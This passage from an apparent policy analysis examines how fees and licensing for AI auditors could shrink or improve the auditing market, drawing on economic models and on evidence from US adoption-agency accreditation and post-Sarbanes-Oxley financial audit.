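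A hypothetical market with two large auditors that hold 30% each and eight small ones that hold 5% each has an HHI of 2 × 900 + 8 × 25 = 2,000, the same as a market of five equal firms. If approval costs drive out four of the small firms and the two large firms take over all their clients, the large firms hold 40% each and the index rises to 3,300, equivalent to about three equal firms. If the surviving small firms take over those clients instead, each grows to 10% and the index rises only to 2,200.

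The number of auditors that leave the market is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know where their clients went. The concentration index also depends on how the market is defined. It would be much lower for Britain's 524 suppliers of AI assurance than for the few organisations that can test a frontier model.

### When auditors share the regulator's bill

When one auditor leaves, approval can also become more expensive for the rest. If an agency recovers its running costs from the auditors on its register, each departure leaves fewer auditors to share those costs. The fee then rises, and more auditors may leave. The same can happen to US adoption agencies, whose fees fund their accreditor.

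California's Government Operations Agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to CalMatters's copy of an August 2025 Senate analysis. The estimate included building an enrolment and complaints system, hiring staff to run it, and helping with enforcement. The Assembly's analysis gives the same range but describes it as an initial cost, and suggests that fees might cover the running costs, so it is unclear how much of the cost would recur. Senate analysts repeated the annual figure in August 2026, after amendments had widened the bill considerably. There seems to be no newer estimate for the enacted version.

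Shared equally, $5 million would come to $10,000 each for 500 auditors, which most could probably afford, but $250,000 each for 20.

To see how a spiral could develop, suppose that 200 auditors register and that their yearly margins before the fee are spread evenly from zero to $200,000. These margins are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Each year the agency sets the fee by dividing its costs equally among the registered auditors, and every auditor whose margin is smaller than the fee leaves.

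| Year | Costs of $5m: auditors (fee) | Costs of $10m: auditors (fee) | Costs of $12m: auditors (fee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ($25,000) | 200 ($50,000) | 200 ($60,000) |
| 2 | 175 ($28,600) | 150 ($66,700) | 140 ($85,700) |
| 3 | 171 ($29,200) | 133 ($75,000) | 114 ($105,000) |
| 4 | 171 ($29,300) | 125 ($80,000) | 95 ($126,300) |
| 5 | 171 ($29,300) | 120 ($83,300) | 74 ($162,900) |
| 6 | 171 ($29,300) | 117 ($85,700) | 37 ($323,100) |
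| Eventually | 171 | 100 | 0 |

With costs of C dollars, the fee is C/n, and each $1,000 of fee drives out one auditor. A stable number therefore has to satisfy n = 200 − C/(1,000n). Its larger solution is

n = 100 + √(10,000 − C/1,000)

This gives about 171 auditors at $5 million and 100 at $10 million. Above $10 million, the expression under the root is negative and no stable number exists, because no fee can raise more than $10 million from these auditors. A fee of $100,000 raises that maximum, with half of them staying. Any higher fee loses more revenue from auditors who leave than it gains from those who stay.

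If the agency expects few auditors to register, the fee needed to recover even modest costs can be high enough to keep them all out. For example, if it expected only 25 auditors and charged each $200,000 to recover $5 million, none of them could make a profit by joining.

The breaking point falls at the top of California's range by coincidence, since the margins are invented. With larger margins or more auditors, the register would survive higher costs. The example also leaves out some things that would slow the spiral. The remaining auditors would pick up the departing auditors' clients and earn larger margins, and the agency's costs should fall with fewer auditors to supervise.

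California doesn't have to start such a spiral either. The enacted law, as CalMatters reproduces it, sets no minimum fee, so the legislature could pay part of the cost from general taxation. But the agency must review the fee periodically, and in a tight budget year it would be tempted to recover the whole cost from the auditors.

Even less is known about the cost of the state's IVO designations. A January 2026 Senate analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, included in GovBuddy's history of the bill, called the cost of designation "unknown, potentially significant". There will be far fewer IVOs than registered auditors, so recovering the full cost from IVOs would require much larger fees.

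### When losing auditors is a gain

A smaller market can serve clients better if the worst auditors are the ones who leave. Hayne Leland worked out the conditions for this in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), which builds on adverse selection.

Suppose that auditors' quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An auditor of quality q will work only for a price of at least R(q), which rises with quality because better auditors have better alternatives. Buyers can judge only the average, so all auditors receive the same price p, which depends on average quality and on how many audits are on offer. The blog Healthcare Economist sets out the solution for this case. Everyone from 0 up to some cut-off q* works, which makes the average quality q*/2, and the cut-off is where the price just covers the best working auditor's alternatives:

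R(q*) = p(q*/2, q*)

Auditors with quality above q* stay out of the market. If one joined, average quality would rise and every audit would be worth more to buyers. But that auditor would receive only the common price, not the value of the improvement, so too few good auditors work.

A minimum standard L shuts out everyone below it. That raises the average to (q* + L)/2 and reduces supply to q* − L, and the condition becomes:

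R(q*) = p((q* + L)/2, q* − L)

An example with invented numbers shows how this can help or hurt. There are 1,000 potential auditors, each able to do one audit, with quality from 0 to 100. An auditor of quality q can do an audit worth q thousand dollars to the client, or earn q²/100 thousand dollars doing something else. Clients pay what the average audit is worth.

| Minimum quality | Auditors working | Average quality | Price | Total value of audits minus cost of auditors' time |
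|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 25 | $25,000 | $8.3m |
| 20 | 453 | 43 | $42,700 | $10.3m |
| 50 | 309 | 65 | $65,500 | $6.7m |

A minimum quality standard of 20 excludes 200 auditors, and the higher price attracts 153 better ones. The market loses 47 auditors overall, but the net value of its work rises by almost a quarter. A standard of 50 raises average quality further but makes the market worse than no standard would. For example, it excludes an auditor of quality 40, whose work would be worth $40,000 and cost $16,000.

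A fee has the opposite effect on who leaves. If each auditor in this example had to pay $4,000 and meet no standard, the best 100 of the 500 working auditors would quit, leaving 400. The best auditors gain the least from auditing because they could earn nearly as much elsewhere. The worst have no such alternatives, so they would stay. Average quality would drop from 25 to 20.

Losing auditors is therefore beneficial only if approval tests the quality of their work and the standard is not too high. An accreditor that mainly examines paperwork imposes something closer to a fee than a quality standard. Leland's model also assumes that someone can measure quality, which DSIT doubted was possible for much of AI assurance.

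Leland's standard helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when demand hardly falls as the price rises, and when better work costs little more to supply. Legally required AI audits probably meet the second condition. Frontier evaluation probably fails the third, since AI developers compete with evaluators for the same researchers and pay them very well. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Certification would often be better than licensing, even where licensing is better than no rule, because it informs buyers without banning anyone.

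Later theory has weakened the case for minimum standards. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger confirmed that markets of this kind tend to deteriorate, but showed that quality need not be too low, and licensing need not help, if opportunity costs fall as quality rises. Carl Shapiro modelled sellers who build reputations and charge a premium for them, and found that even the best possible standard usually removes something that some buyers want. In AI assurance, that might be the light governance review that a small company buys from a small firm. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* concludes that when skill is scarce, a new minimum standard lowers overall welfare by reducing the supply of skilled work, whereas publishing information about sellers raises welfare. That argument implies that the published procedures in California's register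 would do more good than a competence test, provided that buyers can understand them.

### What licensing did in other occupations

The best broad evidence on licensing comes from American occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, who need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey that has asked about licences since 2015. It measures the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state, then compares pay and employment where that share is unusually high or low for both the occupation and the state. The method assumes that these differences are arbitrary, and that states don't license an occupation because its workers are already becoming scarce or expensive.

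Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed cut employment by 29%. Those who remained earned 15% more and worked 3% longer hours, but the extra hours made up for only a small part of the lost labour. Customers valued licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the increase in price. Licensing reduced the combined value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of that loss, because higher pay covered only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

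The results look better for occupations that most states license. By extrapolation, Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing adds an average of 50% to what customers will pay in occupations that every state licenses, and nothing in those that no state does. AI auditing is hard to place on that scale, because the main reason hardly anyone has licensed it yet is that it is new.

Accountants are a closer comparison, and the findings on quality are less encouraging. At different times, US states raised the education required of a certified public accountant from 120 credit hours to 150, in effect adding a fifth year of university. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) uses the staggered timing to compare accountants who qualified under the rule with those who didn't. Fewer candidates, both strong and weak, entered the profession. Those who qualified under the rule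 did no better in the labour market, left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about as well as the others. None of these measures directly tests whether an accountant catches errors, so the rule may have had benefits that they miss. But if the extra year of study had made accountants much better, these measures should have shown some difference.

The rule also affected who could afford to enter. *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) reports that the decline was 13% greater among minority candidates than among others, and data on parental income and financial aid suggest that the cost of the extra year was one reason. If a new AI auditor needed a year to obtain approval, founders with savings or wealthy backers would have a similar advantage, regardless of skill.

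All these studies concern licences for individuals, while most of the AI schemes approve firms. Firms can spread the cost over many employees, so the total amount of auditing might fall by less than 29% even if many small firms left. The exit of small financial auditors from the US market for listed clients is better evidence about firms.

The welfare estimate also leaves out people who neither buy nor sell the service. Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge that licensing construction workers, for instance, may protect passers-by, whose safety the customer has little reason to pay for. This omission matters a great deal for AI audits because if a careless evaluator passes a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on the public, and neither the developer's willingness to pay nor the evaluator's fee reflects it. A standard that removed careless evaluators could therefore be worth a cost that would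 be excessive for licensing dental assistants. But a fee or form that removed evaluators at random would only leave more models unexamined.

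## Intercountry adoption: what accreditation did to the number of agencies

In 2008, accreditation became compulsory for US agencies that arrange adoptions from abroad. The number of agencies fell from 218 that year to 64 in 2025. But adoptions to the United States fell by 94% over the same period, mostly because other countries stopped or restricted them, and many agencies would have closed under any rules. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that accreditation would empty the market for AI audits. Accreditation did drive some adoption agencies out at the start, and it may have hastened departures after 2017.

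Adoption agencies are only partly comparable to AI auditors. They guide families through the process, deal with foreign authorities and supervise partners abroad, but they don't audit anyone. The closest thing to an audit is the home study, an assessment of whether the would-be parents are fit to adopt, which those parents normally pay for. Adoption is therefore useful evidence on what compulsory approval costs small organisations, but poor evidence on independence from clients. Accreditation also brought adoption agencies no new clients, whereas a law that requires AI audits brings clients to auditors, and a foreign government could suddenly take away much of the agencies' work.

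### How accreditation became compulsory

The 1993 Hague Adoption Convention is a treaty meant to prevent the abduction, sale and trafficking of children. Each member country names a central authority to oversee adoptions. In the United States, private organisations commonly arranged adoptions, and some negotiators objected to letting this continue. According to the National Council For Adoption's *Accreditation of Intercountry Adoption Service Providers*, the negotiators compromised by allowing accredited private agencies to work. The council is an advocacy group with a network of adoption agencies.

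The US Intercountry Adoption Act of 2000 put the treaty into American law. It made the State Department the central authority, required it to designate one or more accreditors, and set civil and criminal penalties for providing adoption services without accreditation. The accreditation requirement took effect on 1 April 2008. Accreditation usually lasts four years and requires "substantial" rather than full compliance with federal standards.

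At first the law covered only adoptions from countries that had joined the Convention, so an agency that worked only in Ethiopia, for example, needed no accreditation. The Universal Accreditation Act of 2012 extended the same standards to adoptions from all other countries, starting in July 2014.

The clearest loss from accreditation came before the requirement took effect. More than 325 providers had applied by December 2006, although officials had expected about 200. By April 2008, a little over 220 had completed the process successfully. The accreditors rejected only 12, so a count of rejections would miss most of the loss. According to the council, most of the other 90 or so gave up once they saw how much the standards required or realised that they were exempt.

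Small agencies, those with fewer than 100 cases a year, could hold temporary accreditation for a year or two before having to meet the full standards. In 2010, 22 agencies still had it. By 2011 none did, yet the number of fully accredited agencies had fallen from 210 to 209. Either about 20 small agencies left when they had to meet the full standards, or they qualified while a similar number of others left.

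### Agencies and adoptions by year

The agency counts below come from the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Number of Accredited Adoption Service Providers*. They include a few individuals and for-profit firms, which receive "approval" instead of accreditation. The adoption figures up to 2022 come from Selman (2024), *Global Statistics for Intercountry Adoption*. The last three come from Bates and Gramlich (2025), *International adoptions to the U.S. have slowed to a trickle*; the National Council For Adoption's *NCFA Responds to FY2025 State Department Report on Intercountry Adoption*; and the State Department's *Report to Congress on Intercountry Adoptions*. Years are US fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

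| Year | Accredited agencies | Adoptions to the US | Adoptions per agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 218 | 17,467 | 80 |
| 2009 | 231 | 12,753 | 55 |
| 2010 | 239 | 12,149 | 51 |
| 2011 | 214 | 9,320 | 44 |
| 2012 | 216 | 8,668 | 40 |
| 2013 | 218 | 7,094 | 33 |
| 2014 | 206 | 6,441 | 31 |
| 2015 | 199 | 5,648 | 28 |
| 2016 | 194 | 5,372 | 28 |
| 2017 | 183 | 4,714 | 26 |
| 2018 | 165 | 4,059 | 25 |
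| 2019 | 150 | 2,970 | 20 |
| 2020 | 134 | 1,622 | 12 |
| 2021 | 111 | 1,785 | 16 |
| 2022 | 97 | 1,517 | 16 |
| 2023 | 84 | 1,275 | 15 |
| 2024 | 71 | 1,172 | 17 |
| 2025 | 64 | 973 | 15 |

The last column is only a rough guide because some accredited agencies only do home studies and, before 2014, unaccredited agencies handled some of the adoptions.

Adoptions fell by 59% between 2008 and 2013, but the number of agencies was the same at the end of that period as at the start. Agencies paid for accreditation four years at a time, and many probably hoped that business would recover. The number of agencies then fell by about 4% a year until 2017 and by about 12% a year afterwards. A new accreditor with a new fee structure took over in 2018, but the timing alone doesn't establish that the fees caused the faster decline.

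Departures sped up before the new accreditor published its fees in February 2018, so the fees don't fully explain them. The State Department counts an agency in any fiscal year in which it held accreditation, even for a day, so a departure shows up only in the following year's figure. The drop from 183 to 165 in 2018 therefore reflects agencies that had left by the end of September 2017. Those agencies may already have been reacting to stricter oversight.

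The table can't show the effect of the Universal Accreditation Act because it leaves out any agencies that closed rather than apply for accreditation. If many unaccredited agencies had joined the system in 2014, the count should have risen, but it fell by 12 that year and seven the next. Some agencies that worked only outside the Convention may have closed instead. Those closures may explain why Chuck Johnson, the council's president, estimated in 2017 that the number of agencies had fallen by about 40% since the Convention took effect, compared with the official figure of 16%.

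### Why the first national accreditor left

Few organisations ever accredited adoption agencies. Twelve applied for the role after the State Department published its draft rules in 2003. The Department chose the Council on Accreditation (COA), a private body that worked nationally, and Colorado's Department of Human Services, which covered only agencies in that state. Colorado stopped in March 2013, leaving COA as the only accreditor. A State Department notice records that COA agreed in July 2016 to continue for another five years. Fifteen months later, COA gave notice that it would stop accrediting agencies.

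The Chronicle of Social Change traced the break to a dispute over foreign partners. Agencies had long needed formal supervision agreements with the people who handled their cases abroad. In 2017 the Department told COA to require agencies to sign such agreements with other partners too, including state-run orphanages. Johnson said that some foreign governments prohibited their institutions from signing, and that others objected because they supervised the agencies, not the reverse. COA warned that the changes would reduce adoptions, threaten small agencies with much higher accreditation costs, and price out families.

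Suzanne Lawrence, the Department's special adviser on children's issues, replied that these rules were not new. The Department had also been embarrassed in 2016, when an agency called European Adoption Consultants faced suspension shortly after its accreditation was renewed. COA had relied partly on unpaid reviewers from other agencies to read and score files, and the Department decided that paid staff should do all such work.

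The Intercountry Adoption Accreditation and Maintenance Entity (IAAME), a new non-profit run by a Florida child-welfare organisation, replaced COA. The Department had designated IAAME in July 2017, before COA gave notice. COA's contract required it to stay for up to 14 months, and agencies kept the accreditation COA had granted them. Those two terms probably did the most to prevent an interruption. If COA could have left at once, or if its accreditations had ended with its contract, about 180 agencies might have lost the right to work while IAAME hired its staff.

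### What the new fees cost

COA based its main fee on an agency's revenue from Convention adoptions and added $875 a year for oversight, according to the Council on Accreditation's *FY2016-2017 COA Fee Schedule*. IAAME based its main fee on the number of adoptions and charged $500 per case for oversight. The State Department defended the change in its *IAAME Fee Schedule, Explanation, and FAQ* (2018), saying that small agencies had been paying more than their share. The department expected fees to fall by over 25% for the smallest agencies and those that only did home studies.

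That forecast left out the $500 charge, which officials assumed agencies would pass on to families. The table includes it and shows what an agency renewing its accreditation would pay over four years, excluding site visits. The last two columns use the fee schedules that took effect in December 2022, when a second accreditor, the Center for Excellence in Adoption Services (CEAS), began work. The Department set them out in *Approved Fee Schedules for Accrediting Entities, IAAME and CEAS* (2022).

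| New cases per year | COA, 2016–17 | IAAME, 2018 | IAAME, December 2022 | CEAS, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (home studies only) | $11,900 | $8,800 | $21,200 | $15,400 |
| 2 | $11,900 | $12,800 | $21,200 | $21,920 |
| 10 | $11,900 | $32,800 | $50,000 | $53,400 |
| 100 | $18,250 | $220,800 | $365,000 | $356,800 |

The COA column assumes revenue of about $36,000 per adoption, the average cost implied by official estimates at the time. The other columns assume one child per case.

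Even an agency with two cases a year paid slightly more under IAAME than under COA, so hardly any agency that placed children got the promised saving. The largest agencies had the largest percentage increases. Under COA, an agency with ten adoptions a year paid about $300 per adoption and one with 100 paid about $46. Under IAAME's first schedule, they paid $820 and $552, so the relative advantage of large agencies shrank.

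The National Council For Adoption's *New Accrediting Entity Fees Make Intercountry Adoption Prohibitively Expensive* (2018) cited IAAME's own estimate that the per-case charge would raise $2.1 million a year. The Chronicle of Social Change later reported that several agencies projected four-year oversight costs of between $60,000 and $370,446, though each had expected to pay $3,500. IAAME's head, Stephen Pennypacker, answered that about 100 of the 160 remaining agencies arranged fewer than ten adoptions a year and would pay less for reaccreditation. Some of the extra money was to pay for 20 full-time staff to monitor agencies.

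Critics also asked the Trump administration to investigate whether officials were deliberately sabotaging intercountry adoption. Carl Risch, the assistant secretary responsible, said foreign countries' loss of trust in American accreditation was the greater threat to adoption, according to infonews.ca.

Ryan Hanlon, then a vice president of the council, said in early 2018, "In four years, I can't imagine there will be 100." There were 97 agencies in 2022, but a pandemic and several foreign closures had occurred in between, so his correct forecast doesn't establish that the fees caused the decline.

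The fees were a small part of what families paid for an adoption. The Department put the $500 charge at 1.4% of the average cost of an adoption in 2018. By 2025 it estimated that all accreditor fees added $916 to $2,098 per adoption, or 2.0% to 4.6% of the median cost of $45,974. An increase of that size would deter some families, but it could hardly explain a 79% fall in adoptions since 2017. Extra staff, paperwork and insurance could cost agencies more than the fees, but there is no official figure for this.

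### A second accreditor, and another departure

IAAME had been the only accreditor for four years when CEAS entered. The published fee schedules don't show that competition between the two lowered prices. Both charged more than IAAME had in 2018, and their prices for agencies that placed children were within a few per cent of each other. Agencies that did only home studies would have saved $5,800 over four years with CEAS, but even they paid far more than before. By law, an accreditor's fees may not exceed the cost of accreditation, and the Department checks this before it approves a schedule, so neither accreditor had much margin to cut. It is harder to tell whether agencies got better service from two accreditors.

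A second accreditor was useful mainly as a backup. In May 2025 IAAME told the State Department that it would withdraw, and it did so on 30 September. CEAS took over every agency the same day, according to the Department's *The Center for Excellence in Adoption Services (CEAS) Assumes Accrediting Entity Role*, which gives no reason for the withdrawal. Three of the four accreditors that have served since 2008 have now left, and if CEAS also leaves, there is no other accreditor to replace it.

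The accreditors plausibly left because their income depended on a shrinking number of adoptions. At a fee of $500 each, the 4,059 adoptions of 2018 would have brought in about $2 million. Even though per-case oversight fees had risen by 63% to 70% since 2018, the 973 adoptions of 2025 would bring in only about $800,000, which two accreditors had to share. Fees rose as cases fell, much like the fee spiral in the earlier example, except that only auditors leave in that example.

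An accreditor for frontier AI evaluators would face the same risk from the start. If it supervised 15 evaluators and depended on their fees, losing a few could make its work financially unviable. An accreditor could also leave over a policy disagreement, as COA did while it still had nearly 200 agencies to accredit.

### Foreign closures and American rules

Two major closures to foreign adoption coincided with changes in American rules. Guatemala halted foreign adoptions in 2008, the year accreditation became compulsory. In Selman's figures for 25 receiving countries, adoptions from Guatemala fell from 4,172 in 2008 to 784 in 2009 and 58 in 2010. Ethiopia banned foreign adoptions in early 2018, within weeks of IAAME's first bills. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effects of both closures would look like effects of accreditation.

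Other closures did not coincide with such a change. Russia barred Americans from adopting there in 2013. China sent 14,484 children to the 25 receiving countries in 2005 but only 2,943 in 2014, as it tightened its requirements. The number fell from 1,065 in 2019 to 11 in 2021, and China formally ended most foreign adoptions in 2024. These four countries accounted for 59% of the total fall across the 25 receiving countries between 2008 and 2022. Most of the fall in adoptions by Americans up to 2015 came from three countries, according to Christianity Today's *Why International Adoptions by Americans Have Hit a 35-Year Low* (2016).

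Comparing the United States with the other 24 receiving countries gives a better test. The National Council For Adoption blamed the State Department's policies for an 80% fall in adoptions to the United States since 2004 in *Council on Accreditation Announces Intent to Terminate Their Role* (2017). From 2004 to 2017, adoptions fell by 79.5% to the United States and by 79.2% to the other countries, where the Department had no authority over agencies.

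After 2017, adoptions did fall faster in the United States than elsewhere. By 2019, before the pandemic, American adoptions had fallen by a further 37% and those in the other countries by 24%. If American adoptions had fallen at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 620 more in 2019, roughly the number that 24 average agencies handled in 2017. Some of that gap may be due to IAAME's fees and stricter oversight. Some must also reflect which countries the children came from, because a closure in China or Ethiopia reduces adoptions most in receiving countries whose agencies relied on it most. The American share of all these adoptions had shifted for such reasons before, falling from 51% to 43% in the year after Guatemala halted intercountry adoptions.

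Most of the other receiving countries also follow the Convention, so this comparison can't detect harm from the rules they share. In *Babies across Borders*, Efrat, Leblang and colleagues tried to isolate that effect by studying adoptions from more than 200 countries and territories to 19 receiving countries between 1993 and 2010. They controlled for the number and health of children who might need adoption. They found that when the Convention was in force in both countries, the pair was less likely to have any adoptions in a given year, and had fewer when there were any.

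Efrat and colleagues attribute this to extra cost and delay, which lead parents to choose countries outside the Convention. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Convention brought checks on consent and new government offices as well as accreditation, and their study can't separate the effects of each. A country might also join because of a scandal that would have reduced adoptions anyway. The data end in 2010, before the Universal Accreditation Act and the later fees.

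Closures abroad therefore explain most of the collapse in adoptions, which in turn explains most of the decline in the number of agencies. Convention rules as a whole probably reduced adoptions further. American accreditation fees had a smaller and much less certain effect.

### Denmark's last agency

Bates and Gramlich report that intercountry adoption to Denmark effectively ended when the country's only agency for it closed in early 2024. These adoptions had already fallen from 528 in 2004 to 41 in 2022, so the closure is weak evidence that accreditation shrinks markets, though it is better evidence of what happens when a country depends on one provider.

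Demand had not disappeared, since the 41 adoptions in 2022 were nearly twice the 23 in 2020. At the American average of 16 per agency, 41 adoptions would have supported two or three agencies. American families whose agency gave up its accreditation could move to another, but Danish families had no other agency. The Netherlands, by contrast, chose to end foreign adoptions and announced in December 2024 that it would phase them out by 2030, which gives families several years to plan.

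Frontier AI evaluation could end up in nearly the same position as Danish adoption if strict licensing left only one qualified firm. If that firm closed, lost its licence or declined the work, a developer could not get an audit it needed by law. The government would have to suspend the requirement, hurriedly lower the standard, or stop the developer from releasing models.

### Whether accreditation reduced abuse

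Serious abuses led to the Convention. Intermediaries paid birth families for children, or told them that a child was going away only for a while. Others abducted children from orphanages. Guatemala stopped foreign adoptions amid concern about corruption and trafficking, which left about 4,000 would-be American parents uncertain whether they could adopt. South Korea decided in 2025 to end private international adoptions after a government inquiry found irregularities going back decades.

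Efrat and colleagues describe a dispute over how common such abuse was. Critics believe that many or even most internationally adopted children were obtained illegitimately, while defenders say there is no hard evidence for this. Without an agreed starting figure, nobody can calculate how much accreditation achieved. The National Council For Adoption says that no comprehensive assessment of abuses exists, and uses this to question whether stricter oversight was needed. The lack of an assessment is equally a reason to doubt claims that the earlier system was good enough.

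The indirect evidence is mixed. European Adoption Consultants got its accreditation renewed shortly before its suspension, so the check failed in at least one important case. Accreditors have since punished agencies. IAAME (2025) lists one that lost its accreditation in 2019 and another, Adopolis, that it suspended for five weeks in 2021 and that was still accredited in September 2025. These records show that the accreditor acted, but they don't show whether children were safer as a result. The Department also reports that 14 placements broke down in 2025 before the adoption was final, but those involved families who couldn't meet a child's needs. Many states supplied no 2025 figures on adopted children who had entered foster care.

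Efrat and colleagues found that countries with better regulation were more likely to have some foreign adoptions but had fewer in total. They suggest that good regulation may filter out illegitimate cases. If so, some of the lost adoptions should never have happened, and some of the lost agencies may have depended on such adoptions.

### Unaccredited routes

Until 2014, families could lawfully avoid the accreditation requirement by adopting from a country outside the Convention, and many did. Selman (2017) reports in *Parents are forced to look elsewhere* that American parents increasingly looked to Africa as other programmes shrank. Across the 25 receiving countries, Africa's share of adoptions rose from 7% in 2004 to 27% in 2012, then fell to 18% by 2016. Adoptions from Uganda, which has never joined the Convention, grew from 17 in 2004 to 296 in 2013.

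Avoidance of accreditation may explain part of this, and Efrat and colleagues' results are consistent with that. But adoptions from Ethiopia had already doubled between 2004 and 2007, before the American requirement began, and parents who could no longer adopt from Guatemala had to look elsewhere. The later fall in Africa's share coincides with both the Universal Accreditation Act and new restrictions in Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

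Agencies can still do some work without accreditation. An unaccredited agency cannot take overall responsibility for a case, but it can provide services under an accredited agency's supervision, as the State Department's *Adoption Notice* explained when one agency gave up its accreditation in 2017. Providers that do only home studies can also be exempt. The State Department says that a significant number of those that left were home-study providers that had never needed accreditation and kept working without it. The fall from 218 to 64 therefore overstates how many agencies stopped working, though the Department doesn't say by how much.

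It is impossible to tell from the official adoption figures how many families used unlawful intermediaries, because the figures are broken down by the child's country of origin and not by the status of whoever arranged the adoption. Some would-be parents may have given up on adoption altogether. Bates and Gramlich note that international surrogacy is reportedly growing and that no international body regulates it. Their figures don't link that growth to accreditation, but any parents who switched to surrogacy would have moved from a heavily supervised route to one with far fewer common rules.

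## Financial audit: small-firm exits and the dominance of four firms

Financial auditors resemble AI auditors more closely than adoption agencies do, because a company pays them to check its claims about itself. In the United States, auditors of listed companies have had to register with a public regulator since 2003. Hundreds of small auditors left the market around that time, and four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four) now audit nearly every large company. Registration probably helped push out many of the small auditors, but the Big Four were already dominant before it was required.

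### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required

For almost 25 years before 2002, American audit firms regulated themselves through peer review, with one firm checking another's work. The collapse of the energy company Enron and other accounting scandals discredited that arrangement. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit regulator overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

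Section 102 of the act makes it unlawful for an unregistered firm to prepare or issue an audit report on a public company, or to take part in preparing one. Registration therefore works as a licence. An applicant must disclose its public clients and the fees they pay, its accountants, its quality-control policies and any legal proceedings against it, and the PCAOB can reject the application. Completing the form could take a small firm more than 100 hours.

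Under Section 104, PCAOB staff inspect firms by reviewing the files of selected audits. They inspect firms with more than 100 public clients every year and other firms at least every three years. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in individual audits, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Section 105 lets the PCAOB investigate firms, fine them and revoke their registration.

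The PCAOB gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, so when an auditor leaves, the remaining auditors' fees hardly change. The fee spiral that could threaten California's register is therefore not a serious risk for the PCAOB.

*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* compares auditors outside the Big Four from 2000 to 2011. Its evidence indicates that clients of annually inspected firms may get better audits but pay significantly higher fees than clients of firms inspected every three years. The annually inspected firms are also larger, which could explain part of both differences.

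### More than 600 exits

*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Most of these auditors must have had a very small share of the market. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study the act required from GAO, Congress's audit office, surveyed the largest firms and found only 97 with ten or more SEC-registered corporate clients. A 2003 press report, *Small accounting firms exit auditing*, put the number of firms auditing public companies at 850, which implies that about 750 had nine or fewer such clients. A firm with one public client had to cover the whole cost of registration and inspection from that client's fee, and could avoid the cost by dropping the client and keeping its private ones.

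The same press report quoted a consultant who expected the 850 firms to fall below 100 within two years, which didn't happen. More than 500 smaller firms now audit, or play a substantial part in auditing, over 3,200 public companies, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Debuts New Resource Page for Smaller Audit Firms*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes firms that only help with an audit. Still, the market has many small firms after 600 exits, partly because others entered.

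### Were the auditors that left worse?

DeFond and Lennox found that the auditors that left were of lower quality than those that stayed on two measures. The first was whether a firm had avoided peer review by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, and whether it had broken PCAOB rules. The second was how severe its peer-review and inspection reports were.

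DeFond and Lennox also followed the clients of the auditors that left, and found that the new auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that a company may not survive the coming year. Companies may drop an auditor for issuing one, so researchers often treat these opinions as a sign of independence. DeFond and Lennox conclude that PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by giving low-quality auditors a reason to leave. If so, the act worked much like the minimum standard in Leland's model.

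Part of the first measure is open to doubt. A firm that already planned to drop its only public client had little reason to arrange a peer review or learn the PCAOB's rules, so its plan to leave could have caused its poor compliance record. But some evidence suggests that firms avoided peer review to hide problems. A research summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reports that firms began leaving the peer-review programme once PCAOB inspections started, especially if their last review had been unfavourable.

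Another possible explanation for the going-concern result is that a new auditor didn't approve last year's accounts, so it can issue a warning without contradicting itself. Also, more warnings are an improvement only if they go to companies at real risk of failing.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation* (2018), tested the conclusion with two measures based on clients' accounts. The first was discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from managers' estimates rather than from cash or routine accounting. The second was how likely a client was to correct its published accounts later. The study did not find that the small auditors that left between 2002 and 2004 did worse on these measures than the small firms that succeeded them. But it could have missed a real difference because both measures are noisy. For example, a company corrects its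 accounts only if somebody notices the error.

The two studies give fairly good evidence that many of the departing auditors had poor compliance records, but much weaker evidence that their clients' accounts became more accurate. Similarly, if an accreditor of AI auditors judged success by how well auditors followed its rules, the market would appear to improve as non-compliant firms left, whether or not any auditor had become better at finding dangerous models.

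### Other reasons to leave

The act applied to every auditor of public companies at about the same time, so DeFond and Lennox could compare auditors that left with auditors that stayed, but they couldn't observe the same market without the act. They also couldn't separate the effects of the registration form, the fear of inspection, and the other changes after Enron.

One of those changes was that small companies were leaving the stock market. In *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley studied acquisitions of public companies to see whether private buyers became more common for American companies than for foreign ones, which the act didn't cover. Their results suggest that the act drove small companies out of public markets in its first year. But GAO found in 2006 that the companies going private in 2004 were small and made up only 2%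 of all public companies. Some auditors with a single public client could have lost it this way, but that is unlikely to account for most of the 600 audit-firm exits.

The act also created a lot of audit work, most of which went to larger firms. From 2004, section 404 required the bigger public companies to have their internal financial controls audited, and total audit fees rose by nearly $4 billion, or about 70%, in one year. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, and at that point had delayed it until 2007. In the entry model, the fixed cost F rose for all audit firms, but the market S grew mainly for those with large clients. A law on AI audits could have the same effect if it required every auditor to be approved but only the largest developers to be audited.

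### From eight firms to four before registration

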